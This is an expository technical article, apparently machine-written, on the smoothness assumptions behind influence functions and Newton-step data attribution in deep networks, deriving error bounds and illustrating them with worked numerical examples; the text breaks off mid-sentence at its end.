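# Smoothness assumptions behind influence functions in deep networks

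## What influence functions estimate and what smoothness means

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one of its training examples were removed or reweighted. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how much a single observation can change a fitted value. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning to trace a prediction back to the data behind it. The estimate uses first and second derivatives of the loss at the parameters where training ended, so its accuracy depends on how quickly those derivatives change nearby. A smoothness assumption limits that rate of change, but deep networks violate several of the usual assumptions.

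Suppose a language model answers that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. A user might ask which training examples made the model give this answer, and whether the answer would change without them. These are questions of data attribution, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or reweighted. The direct method, leave-one-out retraining, removes one example, trains the model again and compares the results, so it needs a full training run for every example. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) scored about five million sentences for their influence on facts of this kind in GPT-2-type models. The direct method would have required about five million training runs.

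### The influence formula

Let θ stand for the parameters, the numbers a network learns, and let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on training example i, a measure of how badly the model with parameters θ does on it. Give each of the n examples a data weight wᵢ. The training loss is then

L(θ, w) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Setting wⱼ to 0 removes example j. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) also uses these weights to represent leaving out any k examples (k zeros) and the bootstrap, where some examples count twice or more. The symbol θ̂(w) denotes the parameters that minimize the training loss under weights w, and plain θ̂ denotes those parameters when all the weights are 1.

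Influence functions use the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ(θ) is the vector of first derivatives of the loss with respect to θ, and points in the direction of steepest increase. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, here evaluated at θ̂ with all weights equal to 1. Its eigenvalues measure curvature, so the loss bends sharply in directions with large eigenvalues and is nearly flat in directions with eigenvalues near zero.

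At a minimum the gradient of the training loss is zero, and this stays true as the weights vary:

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂(w)) = 0.

Now nudge wⱼ. The left side changes because example j's gradient counts for more or less, and also because θ̂ moves, which changes all the gradients at a rate given by H. The two effects must cancel:

(1/n) ∇ℓⱼ(θ̂) + H · dθ̂/dwⱼ = 0, so dθ̂/dwⱼ = −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓⱼ(θ̂).

Removing the example lowers wⱼ by 1, which gives a predicted shift in the parameters of +(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓⱼ(θ̂). Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example turns this into a prediction about the model's answer:

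change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ_test(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓⱼ(θ̂).

A training example scores high when its gradient is large, aligns with the gradient of the test loss, and points in a direction where the training loss is flat. Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, as measuring how much the other training examples resist the removal of that example. They resist little in a flat direction, so the parameters can move more easily.

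Sign conventions cause some confusion. Koh and Liang report the effect of giving an example more weight, so their formula has a minus sign and a positive score marks a harmful example, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains. Under the removal convention used above, a positive score marks a helpful example.

If we fit one parameter θ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − xᵢ)², the best θ is the mean, 4, and H is 1. If we then remove the 10, the influence function formula predicts that θ will shift by (4 − 10)/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The mean of the remaining numbers is 2, so the true shift is −2. The formula underestimates the shift because H still includes the removed example. The Newton-step estimate replaces H with the Hessian of the retained data, here 3/4, and predicts a shift of exactly −2. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) point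 out in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that this estimate is exact for every quadratic loss. It also takes much more computation, because each new set of deletions needs a new inverse, while influence functions reuse one.

Going from parameters to test loss adds another error. If the test number is 3, its loss before the removal is 0.5, and the influence formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1.5 to −1, which is impossible. Retraining leaves the loss at 0.5. Removing one of four examples is a large change, and both errors would be far smaller with thousands of examples.

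### Conditions and damping

Koh and Liang assumed that θ̂ minimizes the training loss, and that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex with a positive definite Hessian H, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. The derivation uses the minimum to set the gradient at θ̂ to zero, twice differentiability to define H, and positive definiteness to invert it. Strict convexity alone does not guarantee that H is invertible. For example, θ⁴ is strictly convex, but its second derivative is 0 at the minimum.

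Neural networks usually violate these conditions, as Sindlinger and colleagues note. Their Hessians often have zero or negative eigenvalues, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. The standard fix is damping, which replaces H with H + λI and so adds a positive number λ to every eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 5, 0.01 and −0.02, their inverses are 0.2, 100 and −50, so the two nearly flat directions dominate every score and one of them has the wrong sign. With λ = 0.1, the inverses become about 0.2, 9 and 12.5.

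λ has to exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue for this to work. Many methods therefore first swap H for the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues, so that any positive λ will do, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain. Koh and Liang observed that damping amounts to adding an L2 penalty, a term proportional to the squared length of θ. The damped formula therefore answers a slightly different question from the original one.

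### Lipschitz constants and strong convexity

Even where every condition holds, the formula is exact only for an infinitesimal change in the weights. Deleting an example changes its weight by a full unit. The parameters travel some distance, and the gradients and the Hessian change along the way. Four constants limit how much can happen on that journey. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, assume all four at once, which is common in work on data deletion. (Papers in that area often write w for the parameters. Here w always means data weights.)

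A loss is **L-Lipschitz** if its value changes by at most L per unit of movement in θ:

|ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ′)| ≤ L ‖θ − θ′‖.

The loss θ² has slope 2θ, so L = 10 works for θ between −5 and 5, but no finite L works on the whole line.

The **gradient-Lipschitz constant β** limits how fast the gradient changes:

‖∇ℓ(θ) − ∇ℓ(θ′)‖ ≤ β ‖θ − θ′‖.

The loss θ² has gradient 2θ, so β = 2. A loss with a finite β is called smooth, a stricter use of the word than is usual in mathematics. The loss θ⁴ has derivatives of every order, but it is not smooth in this sense because its second derivative, 12θ², grows without limit.

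Many papers define β differently, by requiring that the loss never exceed its tangent by more than (β/2)‖θ − θ′‖². *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) uses this definition. For the convex losses in that paper, the two definitions are equivalent. For non-convex losses they can differ, because the tangent condition limits only upward curvature. For example, −θ⁴ never rises above its tangents, but its gradient changes at an unbounded rate. The gradient definition is therefore safer for deep networks, whose losses are generally non-convex.

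The **Hessian-Lipschitz constant M** does the same for curvature:

‖∇²ℓ(θ) − ∇²ℓ(θ′)‖ ≤ M ‖θ − θ′‖,

where the norm on the left is the largest stretch the matrix applies to any unit vector. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so M = 0, and this is why the Newton step was exact in the example with four numbers. Neither β nor M guarantees the other. The loss |θ|³/3 has second derivative 2|θ|, which gives M = 2 and no finite β. The loss max(0, θ)² has β = 2, but its second derivative jumps from 0 to 2 at the origin, and no finite M can cover a jump.

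**Strong convexity μ** is a floor under the curvature. Every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least μ > 0, or equivalently

ℓ(θ) ≥ ℓ(θ′) + ∇ℓ(θ′)ᵀ(θ − θ′) + (μ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

For θ², μ = 2. This lower bound on the curvature guarantees that H⁻¹ exists and that its eigenvalues are at most 1/μ. However, the gradient of a strongly convex loss keeps growing with distance from the minimum, so the loss cannot be L-Lipschitz everywhere. Regehr and colleagues therefore confine θ to a region of finite diameter.

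The table gives the best constants over the whole line.

| Loss in one parameter | L | β | M | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ² | none | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| \|θ\|³/3 | none | none | 2 | 0 |
| max(0, θ)² | none | 2 | none | 0 |
| θ⁴ | none | none | none | 0 |
| log(1 + e^(−θ)) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.096 | 0 |
| log(1 + e^(−θ)) + 0.005θ² | none | 0.26 | 0.096 | 0.01 |

The last two rows involve log(1 + e^(−θ)), the logistic loss, which is the standard loss for a two-way classifier. Let σ be the probability the model gives to the correct label. The second derivative is σ(1 − σ), which peaks at 1/4 when σ = ½. The third derivative has size σ(1 − σ)|1 − 2σ|. Doikov and Richtárik (2018), in *Randomized Block Cubic Newton Method*, show that it peaks at 1/(6√3), or about 0.096, when σ = ½ ± 1/√12. With an input vector x in place of a single number, the three constants become ‖x‖, ‖x‖²/4 and ‖x‖³/(6√3), so they stay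 finite as long as the inputs are bounded. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, use 1/4 for the third constant with inputs of length at most 1, which is valid but 2.6 times larger than necessary.

The logistic loss is not strongly convex. Its curvature is 0.25 at θ = 0, about 0.007 at θ = 5 and about 0.00005 at θ = 10. The loss is nearly flat where the model is confident, so no positive μ holds everywhere. An L2 penalty with coefficient λ fixes this in theory by raising the minimum curvature to μ = λ, as in the last row. Rubinstein and Hopkins argue that this helps little, since the λ that gives the best test loss is small and shrinks as the dataset grows. Earlier error bounds divide by μ³, so a λ of 0.01 multiplies them by a million.

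All these figures are global, meaning they hold for every θ. Local versions hold only in a stated region or along a stated path, and they can be much easier to satisfy. For example, the loss θ⁴ has β = 12 and M = 24 between −1 and 1, but no finite β or M globally. Giordano and colleagues need a Lipschitz Hessian only near the trained solution. Rubinstein and Hopkins need curvature bounds only around the Newton step, which one can compute without retraining.

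### Smoothness in the parameters and smoothness in the input

Much of the writing on neural networks uses "Lipschitz" to describe how much a model's output changes when its input changes, such as when someone alters a few pixels of an image. That property matters for robustness to manipulated inputs. The constants above instead describe the effect of changing θ with the data held fixed. With the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−θx)), the slope in θ is at most |x| and the slope in x is at most |θ|. At θ = 100 and x = 0.5, the second bound is 200 times the first.

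One variant of the method uses both kinds of smoothness. Koh and Liang also estimated the effect of replacing a training input x with x + δ. They treated this as shifting weight from the old example to the new one, which needs no smoothness in x and so works even for discrete inputs such as text. For small changes to continuous inputs, they approximated the effect by differentiating the loss's gradient in θ with respect to x, which requires the loss to be differentiable in both θ and x.

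### Guarantees that rest on the constants

The best-known guarantee bounds the distance between the estimated parameters and those that retraining would give. M limits how much the Hessian can change between the original and estimated parameters, and μ converts the gradient that remains at the estimate into a bound on its distance from the retrained parameters.

A separate guarantee concerns the stability of the scores. People who act on a ranking of training examples want it to survive small changes in the data or the final parameters. If θ moves by a distance r, each gradient in the formula changes by at most βr and the Hessian by at most Mr. The inverse Hessian then changes by at most Mr/μ², provided the floor μ holds at both points. With M = 0.1 and r = 0.1, this bound on the inverse Hessian's change is 0.01 when μ = 1 and 100 when μ = 0.01.

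Certified deletion, or certified unlearning, requires more than a model close to the retrained one. Guo and colleagues require that for any set of possible models, the probability of ending up in it after deletion be within a factor of e^ε of the probability after training without the example. For ε = 0.1, that means within about 10%. They show why a small distance is not enough with a regression in which each example affects its own coefficient. A model that never saw example i has a coefficient of exactly zero there, so even a tiny leftover value reveals that the example was once in the data. Adding enough random noise hides the leftover. Basaran and colleagues add noise in proportion to their bound on the distance to the retrained model, which they compute from L, β, M and μ. If the true constants are worse than the assumed ones, the noise may be too small and the guarantee is no longer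 proven. Regehr and colleagues prove a deletion guarantee with conditions on L, β and μ but not M, because their method retrains on the retained data instead of extrapolating from a Hessian.

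## How the error bounds are derived

The usual error bound for the Newton-step estimate follows from M and μ in a few lines. The bound for the influence function needs one more term.

### From a leftover gradient to a distance

Suppose we remove k of the n training examples. Let the retained loss R(θ) be the summed losses of the remaining examples divided by n, and let θ* be its minimizer, where retraining would end. Let g be the summed gradients of the removed examples at θ̂, also divided by n. The gradients of all n examples sum to zero at θ̂, so the gradient of R there is −g. The Newton step is then s = H_R⁻¹g, where H_R is the Hessian of R at θ̂, and the estimate of θ* is θ̂ + s.

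As the parameters move from θ̂ to θ̂ + s, the Hessian along the way determines how the gradient changes:

∇R(θ̂ + s) = −g + ∫₀¹ ∇²R(θ̂ + ts) s dt.

If the Hessian stayed equal to H_R throughout, the integral would be H_R s = g and the gradient at the estimate would be zero. Any leftover gradient therefore comes from changes in the Hessian:

∇R(θ̂ + s) = ∫₀¹ [∇²R(θ̂ + ts) − H_R] s dt.

At a fraction t of the step, the parameters have moved t‖s‖, so the Hessian has changed by at most Mt‖s‖. Multiplying by ‖s‖ and integrating over t gives

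‖∇R(θ̂ + s)‖ ≤ (M/2)‖s‖².

Under strong convexity, the gradient grows by at least μ for each unit of distance from the minimum. A point with a gradient of length a is therefore at most a/μ from θ*:

‖θ̂ + s − θ*‖ ≤ M‖s‖²/(2μ).

The step itself has length at most ‖g‖/μ, so

‖θ̂ + s − θ*‖ ≤ M‖g‖²/(2μ³).

Two of the three factors of μ come from squaring the step length, and the third comes from converting the gradient into a distance. If every training example's gradient at θ̂ has norm at most G, then ‖g‖ is at most kG/n and the bound becomes Mk²G²/(2μ³n²). *Approximate Cross-validation* (Wilson, Kasy and Mackey, 2020) proves this bound for k = 1.

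The same reasoning also bounds the error of estimating that the parameters do not move at all. The gradient of R at θ̂ has length ‖g‖, so θ* is at most ‖g‖/μ from θ̂. The Newton-step bound is tighter only if M‖g‖ < 2μ², which is hard to satisfy when μ is small.

### A one-variable example

Let θ̂ = 0, and let the retained loss have gradient hθ + Mθ²/2 − g. The loss has curvature h + Mθ, so h is the curvature at the starting point and M is its rate of change. The Newton estimate is g/h. In the table, g = 0.1 and μ is the lowest curvature between the starting point and the true minimum.

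| M | h | Newton estimate | True minimum | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.0046 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.0056 | 0.0070 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | none | – | – |

With h = 1 and M = 1, the bound is nearly tight. Lowering h to 0.1 makes the Newton step ten times longer, and the curvature rises from 0.1 to 1.1 along the step, so the estimate far overshoots the minimum. The bound grows a thousandfold, while the actual error grows about 140-fold. The bound is loose here because it uses the lowest curvature everywhere.

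When M = −1, the curvature falls as θ increases. With h = 0.1, it reaches zero at θ = 0.1, where the gradient is still −0.095. Beyond that point the gradient becomes more negative, so the loss keeps falling as θ increases and has no stationary point. The Newton formula still returns 1.0 because it uses only h and g, which are the same as in the second row.

### The extra error of the influence function

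The influence function replaces H_R with H, the Hessian of all the data. Let H_T be the removed examples' share, so that H = H_R + H_T. A line of algebra gives the gap between the two steps:

s − H⁻¹g = H⁻¹H_T s.

If H also has curvature of at least μ, the gap is at most ‖H_T‖‖g‖/μ². The total error of the influence function is then at most

M‖g‖²/(2μ³) + ‖H_T‖‖g‖/μ².

The second term does not contain M, so this error remains even when the loss is quadratic. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, H_T is 1/4, and the formula gives exactly the gap of −0.5 between the two estimates.

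Wilson and colleagues prove that, when one example is removed, the gap is at most the example's Hessian norm times its gradient norm, divided by μ²n². Both error terms shrink as 1/n², while the shift in the parameters shrinks as 1/n. The error should therefore be small relative to the shift in a large dataset, as long as μ does not shrink with n, and M and the norms of the individual gradients and Hessians do not grow.

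The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the removed example in the second row of the table contributed a curvature of 0.1. The influence estimate is then 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which is closer to the true 0.36 than the Newton estimate of 1.0. The Newton step is usually more accurate, but the bounds do not guarantee that it always is.

*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) derives the same two terms differently, by treating the trained parameters as a function of the data weights and differentiating twice. The influence function is the first-order Taylor approximation, so its error is at most half the largest second derivative along the path from the old weights to the new ones. One part of that derivative contains the third derivative of the loss, which gives the M/μ³ term, and the other contains the change in the Hessian as the weights change,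 which gives the 1/μ² term.

This route requires a solution for every set of weights along the path. The last row of the table fails that requirement because the removed example has a linear loss, and the minimum disappears after the example has lost 5% of its weight. Giordano and colleagues rule out such cases by also assuming that the Hessian stays invertible along the whole path. They show that more Taylor terms can reduce the error further, but each one requires another bounded derivative. Their constants scale poorly with the number of parameters D because they measure the third derivative by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which they expect to grow as D^1.5.

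### Removing groups, and why regularization helps only weakly

The bounds grow with the square of the number of removed examples, so the effect of removing a large group should be hard to estimate accurately. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Their five datasets included hospital records, spam and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They chose most of the groups so that the members resembled one another and removing them would change the model a lot. They then retrained the model without each group.

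The influence estimates were often far too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The Newton step was very close to the true effect in most cases, but less accurate on the hospital data. Most of the influence function's error therefore came from the Hessian it used rather than from curvature changing as the parameters changed.

Their theory makes these assumptions:

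- Every example's loss is convex and twice differentiable, with a Hessian-Lipschitz constant that holds for all θ.
- Training adds an L2 penalty with λ > 0.
- The quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test example, has bounded first and third derivatives.

The resulting bound on the Newton step is the one derived above multiplied by twice the largest slope of the quantity of interest. The factor of two comes from a looser version of the strong convexity step. The proof also has a gap, because it takes the retained loss to have curvature λ plus the smallest eigenvalue of the full-data Hessian, while the assumptions guarantee only λ. The removed examples may have supplied the rest, and curvature can also be lower away from θ̂. The bound that follows from the assumptions has λ³ in the denominator.

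That makes the bound very weak at realistic values of λ. On the Enron spam dataset, cross-validation chose a penalty equivalent to μ = 0.001. Suppose that M = 0.1, each gradient has length 1 and we remove 1% of the examples. The bound on the Newton error is then 5,000, while the bound on the error from assuming no change at all is 10. The Newton bound would be the smaller of the two only if μ exceeded about 0.022. Yet in the experiments the Newton step was accurate on this dataset.

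The older bounds get looser with more data, because the best λ for test loss scales as d/n, where d is the number of parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins show that for logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, these bounds are at least of order k²d/(n²λ³), which becomes k²n/d² at that λ. This grows with n, while the true Newton error shrinks as kd/n². For n = 1,000,000 examples, d = 100 parameters and k = 10 removals, the two expressions are 10,000 and one billionth, ignoring constants and logarithms. In certified deletion, a looser bound also requires adding more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

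Koh and colleagues also show that the good rankings they observed are not guaranteed. They generated 120 synthetic points in 60 dimensions and selected pairs for which the influence step and the Newton step differed most in direction. They then solved for a test input on which the influence and Newton predictions were nearly uncorrelated across these pairs, with opposite signs for some of them. If the removed group consists of copies of one example, the influence estimate has the same sign as the Newton estimate and is never larger in size. However, the ratio between them can vary widely from one example to another, so the ranking can still fail.

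### No loss is both Lipschitz and strongly convex everywhere

The conflict between these two properties, mentioned earlier, has a short proof. Suppose a function f is both L-Lipschitz and μ-strongly convex on the whole space. Take any point θ and move a distance t in opposite directions along a unit vector v. Strong convexity requires

f(θ + tv) + f(θ − tv) − 2f(θ) ≥ μt²,

while the Lipschitz property limits the left side to 2Lt. The two conflict as soon as t > 2L/μ. This argument appears in *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026), which notes that a theorem assuming both properties globally would apply to no function at all. The conflict is well known in optimization. *Tight Dimension Independent Lower Bound on the Expected Convergence Rate* (2018) already described it and credited earlier work.

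Confining θ to a bounded region, as Regehr and colleagues do, removes the conflict. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) bounds the gradients only inside a ball and projects the parameters back into it after each step. The ball's radius r can be at most L/μ, because the gradients at opposite ends of the ball differ by at least 2μr and each has length at most L. With L = 1 and μ = 0.01, the radius is at most 100.

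The derivation at the start of this section avoids the conflict because it needs gradient sizes only at θ̂. Koh and colleagues avoid it by bounding the slope of the quantity of interest, which can be a test loss without the penalty, and requiring strong convexity only of the penalized training loss. The conflict affects papers that make both assumptions about the same loss, as Basaran and colleagues do for deletion. Guarantees in these papers hold only if the bounded region contains every point that the proof uses, including the retrained model.

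### A bound from local conditions

Some earlier proofs require strong convexity only in a region, either between θ̂ and the retrained parameters or near the retrained parameters. This is circular, because locating the region requires knowing the retrained parameters, which are what we are trying to estimate.

Rubinstein and Hopkins solve this by centering the region on the Newton estimate, which we can compute. In its simplest form, their theorem has three conditions:

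1. The retained loss has curvature of at least μ within a distance r of the Newton estimate.
2. At every point on the line from θ̂ to the estimate, the change in the Hessian since θ̂, multiplied by the Newton step s, has length at most C.
3. C/μ < r.

The retained loss then has a local minimum within C/μ of the Newton estimate. If the loss is convex everywhere, this is also the global minimum, so the bound applies to the retrained model.

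The second condition is weaker than requiring a Lipschitz Hessian. It concerns only the Hessian's effect on one vector, so rapid changes in other directions do not matter. If the Hessian is M-Lipschitz along the line, then C = M‖s‖² is enough. A larger r makes the third condition easier to satisfy, but the ball may then include places where the curvature is lower. The full theorem also allows an ellipsoid, which can be narrow in directions where the curvature falls quickly.

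The proof begins with the same integral as before, which shows that the gradient at the Newton estimate has length at most C. In any direction from the estimate, the slope starts at −C or higher and rises by at least μa over a distance a within the ball, so it is positive once a exceeds C/μ. Beyond that distance the loss increases toward the edge of the ball, so its lowest point inside the ball lies within C/μ of the estimate at its center. That point is a local minimum because it is not on the edge.

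In the one-variable example with M = 1 and h = 1, the Newton estimate is 0.1 and C is 0.01. The curvature within r of the estimate is at least 1.1 − r, and the conditions hold for r slightly above 0.0092. The theorem therefore places the minimum within about 0.0092 of the estimate, and the true distance is 0.0046. With M = 1 and h = 0.1, C is 1 and no r satisfies the conditions, although a minimum exists. With M = −1 and h = 0.1, the curvature at the estimate is −0.9, so the first condition fails, which shows without retraining that the estimate has no guarantee.

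### Error rates for logistic regression

Rubinstein and Hopkins analyze how accurate the estimates are for logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, where k and d are both much smaller than √n. The table also includes two rescaled versions of the influence function, explained below. All entries omit constants and logarithmic factors, and those in the last two rows are upper bounds.

| Distance between | k random examples removed | Worst choice of k examples |
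|---|---|---|
| Newton step and retrained model | kd/n² | (kd + k²)/n² |
| Influence function and Newton step | (k + d)√(kd)/n² | (k² + d√(kd))/n² |
| Rescaled influence function and Newton step | (kd + k√(kd))/n² | (kd + k²)/n² |
| Doubly rescaled influence function and Newton step | kd/n² | (kd + k²)/n² |

The first two rows are matching upper and lower bounds, so a better proof could improve them only by logarithmic factors. For random removals, the gap between the influence function and the Newton step is (k + d)/√(kd) times the Newton step's error. This ratio is smallest when k and d are similar, and is about 10 when we remove one training example and the model has 100 parameters. For the worst choice of examples, both errors grow as k² once k is much larger than d, so these rates no longer show an advantage for the Newton step.

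The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, which are a simplification, and fewer parameters than the square root of the number of examples, which is rare in modern models. The Newton step may also be more accurate than the influence function when these assumptions don't hold. It was much more accurate in a simulation with 65,536 examples and 512 parameters, which is too many parameters for the proof to apply, and on movie reviews represented by the fixed outputs of BERT, a language model.

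### Rescaled influence functions

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) keeps much of the Newton step's advantage with little extra computation. It computes a separate Newton step for each removed example and adds the steps together. The results are additive, like ordinary influence scores, so one can find an influential group by picking the highest-scoring examples. For logistic regression and similar models, the correction only divides each influence estimate by 1 − aᵢ, where aᵢ is the example's leverage, a measure of its share of the curvature. In the example with four numbers, each has a leverage of 1/4, and −1.5/(1 − 1/4) gives the correct shift of −2.

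The experiments covered five classification tasks involving images, email and audio, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The rescaled estimates closely matched the results of retraining, while ordinary influence estimates were usually too small. The two methods gave similar results when examples far outnumbered parameters or when regularization was strong. Another experiment added a picture of a car labeled "truck" to the training data. The rescaled estimate was much closer than the ordinary one to the actual effect of removing the picture, so the method could be better at finding poisoned data.

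The theorem on the gap between the rescaled estimate and the full Newton step needs no Hessian-Lipschitz constant, because it uses only derivatives at θ̂. It assumes that each loss is convex, that no example dominates the curvature in any direction, and that the gradients and Hessians of different examples barely overlap. A Lipschitz condition is still needed to bound the gap between the Newton step and the retrained model.

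Adding up single removals does not account for the drop in total curvature when k random examples are removed together, which leaves about (n − k)/n of the original. The doubly rescaled version in the 2026 paper corrects for this by multiplying the sum by n/(n − k). This brings it as close to the Newton step as the Newton step is to retraining, up to logarithmic factors.

### A nearby minimum need not be the retrained model

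Without convexity, the local theorem guarantees only that some local minimum lies near the Newton estimate. Rubinstein and Hopkins acknowledge that a training algorithm may not find that minimum.

The loss (θ² − 1)²/4 has minima at −1 and 1 with a hump between them. Suppose training ended at 1, and removing an example adds −0.01 to the gradient. The Newton estimate is 1.005, which is within 0.0001 of the new loss's nearby minimum. But if we retrain from a starting point to the left of the hump, gradient descent ends near −0.995. The error is then about 2, even though the curvature at both original minima is 2 and every condition of the local theorem holds.

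The bound therefore applies only to the solution we reach by following the minimum as the data weights change. For a convex loss, this is always the retrained model. Retraining a deep network from a new random starting point can reach a different solution, however much M or μ improves near the original one. Deep networks also have zero and negative Hessian eigenvalues, which make the first condition hard to meet.

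### The same shape in a bound for language models

A recent bound for language models has the same dependence on M and μ. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence using only forward passes, without the backward pass that computes gradients and uses a lot of memory. It scores training examples by their expected effect on a small set of target examples. This requires the vector H⁻¹v, where v is the average gradient of the target examples.

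Instead of inverting H, they search for a displacement Δ that changes the training gradient by v. If the Hessian were constant, Δ would equal H⁻¹v. When it varies, Δ depends on the average Hessian between the two points, which differs from H by at most M‖Δ‖/2. If no gradient is longer than G, then Δ has length at most G/μ, so the inverses of the two matrices differ by at most MG/(2μ³). Multiplying by the target gradient v and by the gradient of the training example gives a score error of at most

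MG³/(2μ³)

per target example. This is the Newton-step bound with G in place of ‖g‖, times another G to convert a displacement into a change in loss. The full theorem adds terms for errors in the search and in the estimated gradients.

He and colleagues assume curvature of at least μ only along the path of the search. They accept that even this can be restrictive, since most Hessian eigenvalues of a pretrained language model are close to zero, so they also prove a version that limits the search to a few directions with positive curvature. The factor of μ³ remains, but the target is now an influence score calculated only in those directions.

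Both versions compare the fast score with an exact calculation of the influence formula, and neither bounds the distance to a retrained model. The experiments also use pretrained models that were not first trained to a minimum on the data in question, so the classical interpretation of the score does not strictly apply.

Those experiments test whether the scores select useful training data. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, averaged 50.9 on benchmarks with data chosen by the search method and 49.7 with random data. It averaged 51.7 with a version of the method that replaced the Hessian with the identity matrix and so ignored curvature. Good results at selecting data are therefore weak evidence that the inverse Hessian is accurate or that the assumptions behind the bound hold.

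## Why the smoothness constants of a deep network are unbounded

The error bounds above need a finite M, and the bounds on the stability of scores also need a finite β. Deep networks have neither over the whole parameter space, because each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its weights, so the effect of changing one weight depends on the size of the others. This happens even when every activation (the function applied between layers) is smooth, as tanh and GELU are. ReLU adds a separate problem because it has no second derivative at zero.

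### A network with two weights

The smallest deep network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v. With an input of 1 and a target of 1, the loss is ½(uv − 1)². Its gradient is (v(uv − 1), u(uv − 1)), and its Hessian has these entries:

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | v² | 2uv − 1 |
| **v** | 2uv − 1 | u² |

At the point (u, 0), the bottom-right entry of the Hessian is u², so the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is at least u². This bound grows without limit as u grows, so no finite β holds over the whole plane. Moving a distance of 1, from (u, 0) to (u + 1, 0), changes that entry by 2u + 1 and leaves the others unchanged. This change also grows without limit, so no finite M holds over the whole plane either.

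The minima form the curve uv = 1, where the Hessian's eigenvalues are u² + v² and 0. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both lie on this curve and give the same function, which multiplies the input by 1, but their sharpness (the larger eigenvalue) is 2 and about 100. At (1000, 0.001), the sharpness is about a million.

Greater sharpness does not by itself make influence estimates worse. Suppose the training set has many examples with input 1 and targets that average 1, which changes the loss only by a constant. H has a zero eigenvalue, so we invert only the nonzero one. If the influence formula predicts that removing an example will raise the output from 1 to 1.1, the shifted parameters give an output of 1.1025 at (1, 1) and 1.100001 at (10, 0.1). The prediction is more accurate at (10, 0.1), the sharper minimum, even though the local value of M is about 23 there and about 4 at (1, 1). This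 is because almost all of the movement at (10, 0.1) is in v, and the output is linear in v when u is fixed.

Without damping, the influence scores are the same at both minima. Damping with λ = 0.5 shrinks every score to 80% of its undamped value at (1, 1) and to 99.5% at (10, 0.1), so two networks with identical outputs get different scores.

### How depth makes this worse

With N weights in a row, the loss is ½(w₁w₂…w_N − 1)². If every weight is 2, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 11 for two weights, 436 for four and 245,312 for eight. Patel and Varner (2024), in *Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions*, cite earlier proofs that β is infinite for one-dimensional networks with three hidden layers and for one-dimensional recurrent networks that reuse their weights over three time steps.

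For wider layers, the spectral norm of a weight matrix, the most it stretches any unit vector, plays the part of a single weight. Consider a linear network W_N…W₁x with squared loss, and let sⱼ be the spectral norm of Wⱼ. The Hessian with respect to layer i alone has a norm of at most

‖x‖² ∏ sⱼ², with the product over every layer except i.

When another layer k moves, this Hessian changes at a rate of at most

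2‖x‖² s_k ∏ sⱼ², with the product over every layer except i and k.

For the two-weight network this gives 2u, which matches the growth found above. If the input has length 1 and every layer has spectral norm s, the bound is 2s^(2N−3):

| Layers | s = 1 | s = 1.1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 64 | 486 |
| 8 | 2 | 6.9 | 16,384 | 3.2 million |
| 12 | 2 | 14.8 | 4.2 million | 21 billion |

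The full M can be several times larger than this rate, because it also includes interactions between layers. But the product assumes that every matrix receives its input in the direction it stretches most, which need not happen in a real network.

Nonlinear activations add terms for their own slopes and curvature. In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, Ju, Li and Zhang (2022) bound how much worse a fine-tuned network does on new data than on its training data by analyzing how the Hessian of every layer responds to changes in the weights. Their theorem assumes that the activations and the loss have Lipschitz first and second derivatives. The Taylor expansion error goes into a term that shrinks as n^(−3/4), where n is the number of training examples. That term can include any constant that does not grow with n, but an influence bound for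 a dataset of a given size needs the actual value of M.

### Smoothness on bounded sets

The weakest remedy is to ask for finite constants only in a bounded region. If the second and third derivatives of a loss are continuous, β and M are finite on every ball. For the two-weight network and a ball of radius r around the origin, they are exactly

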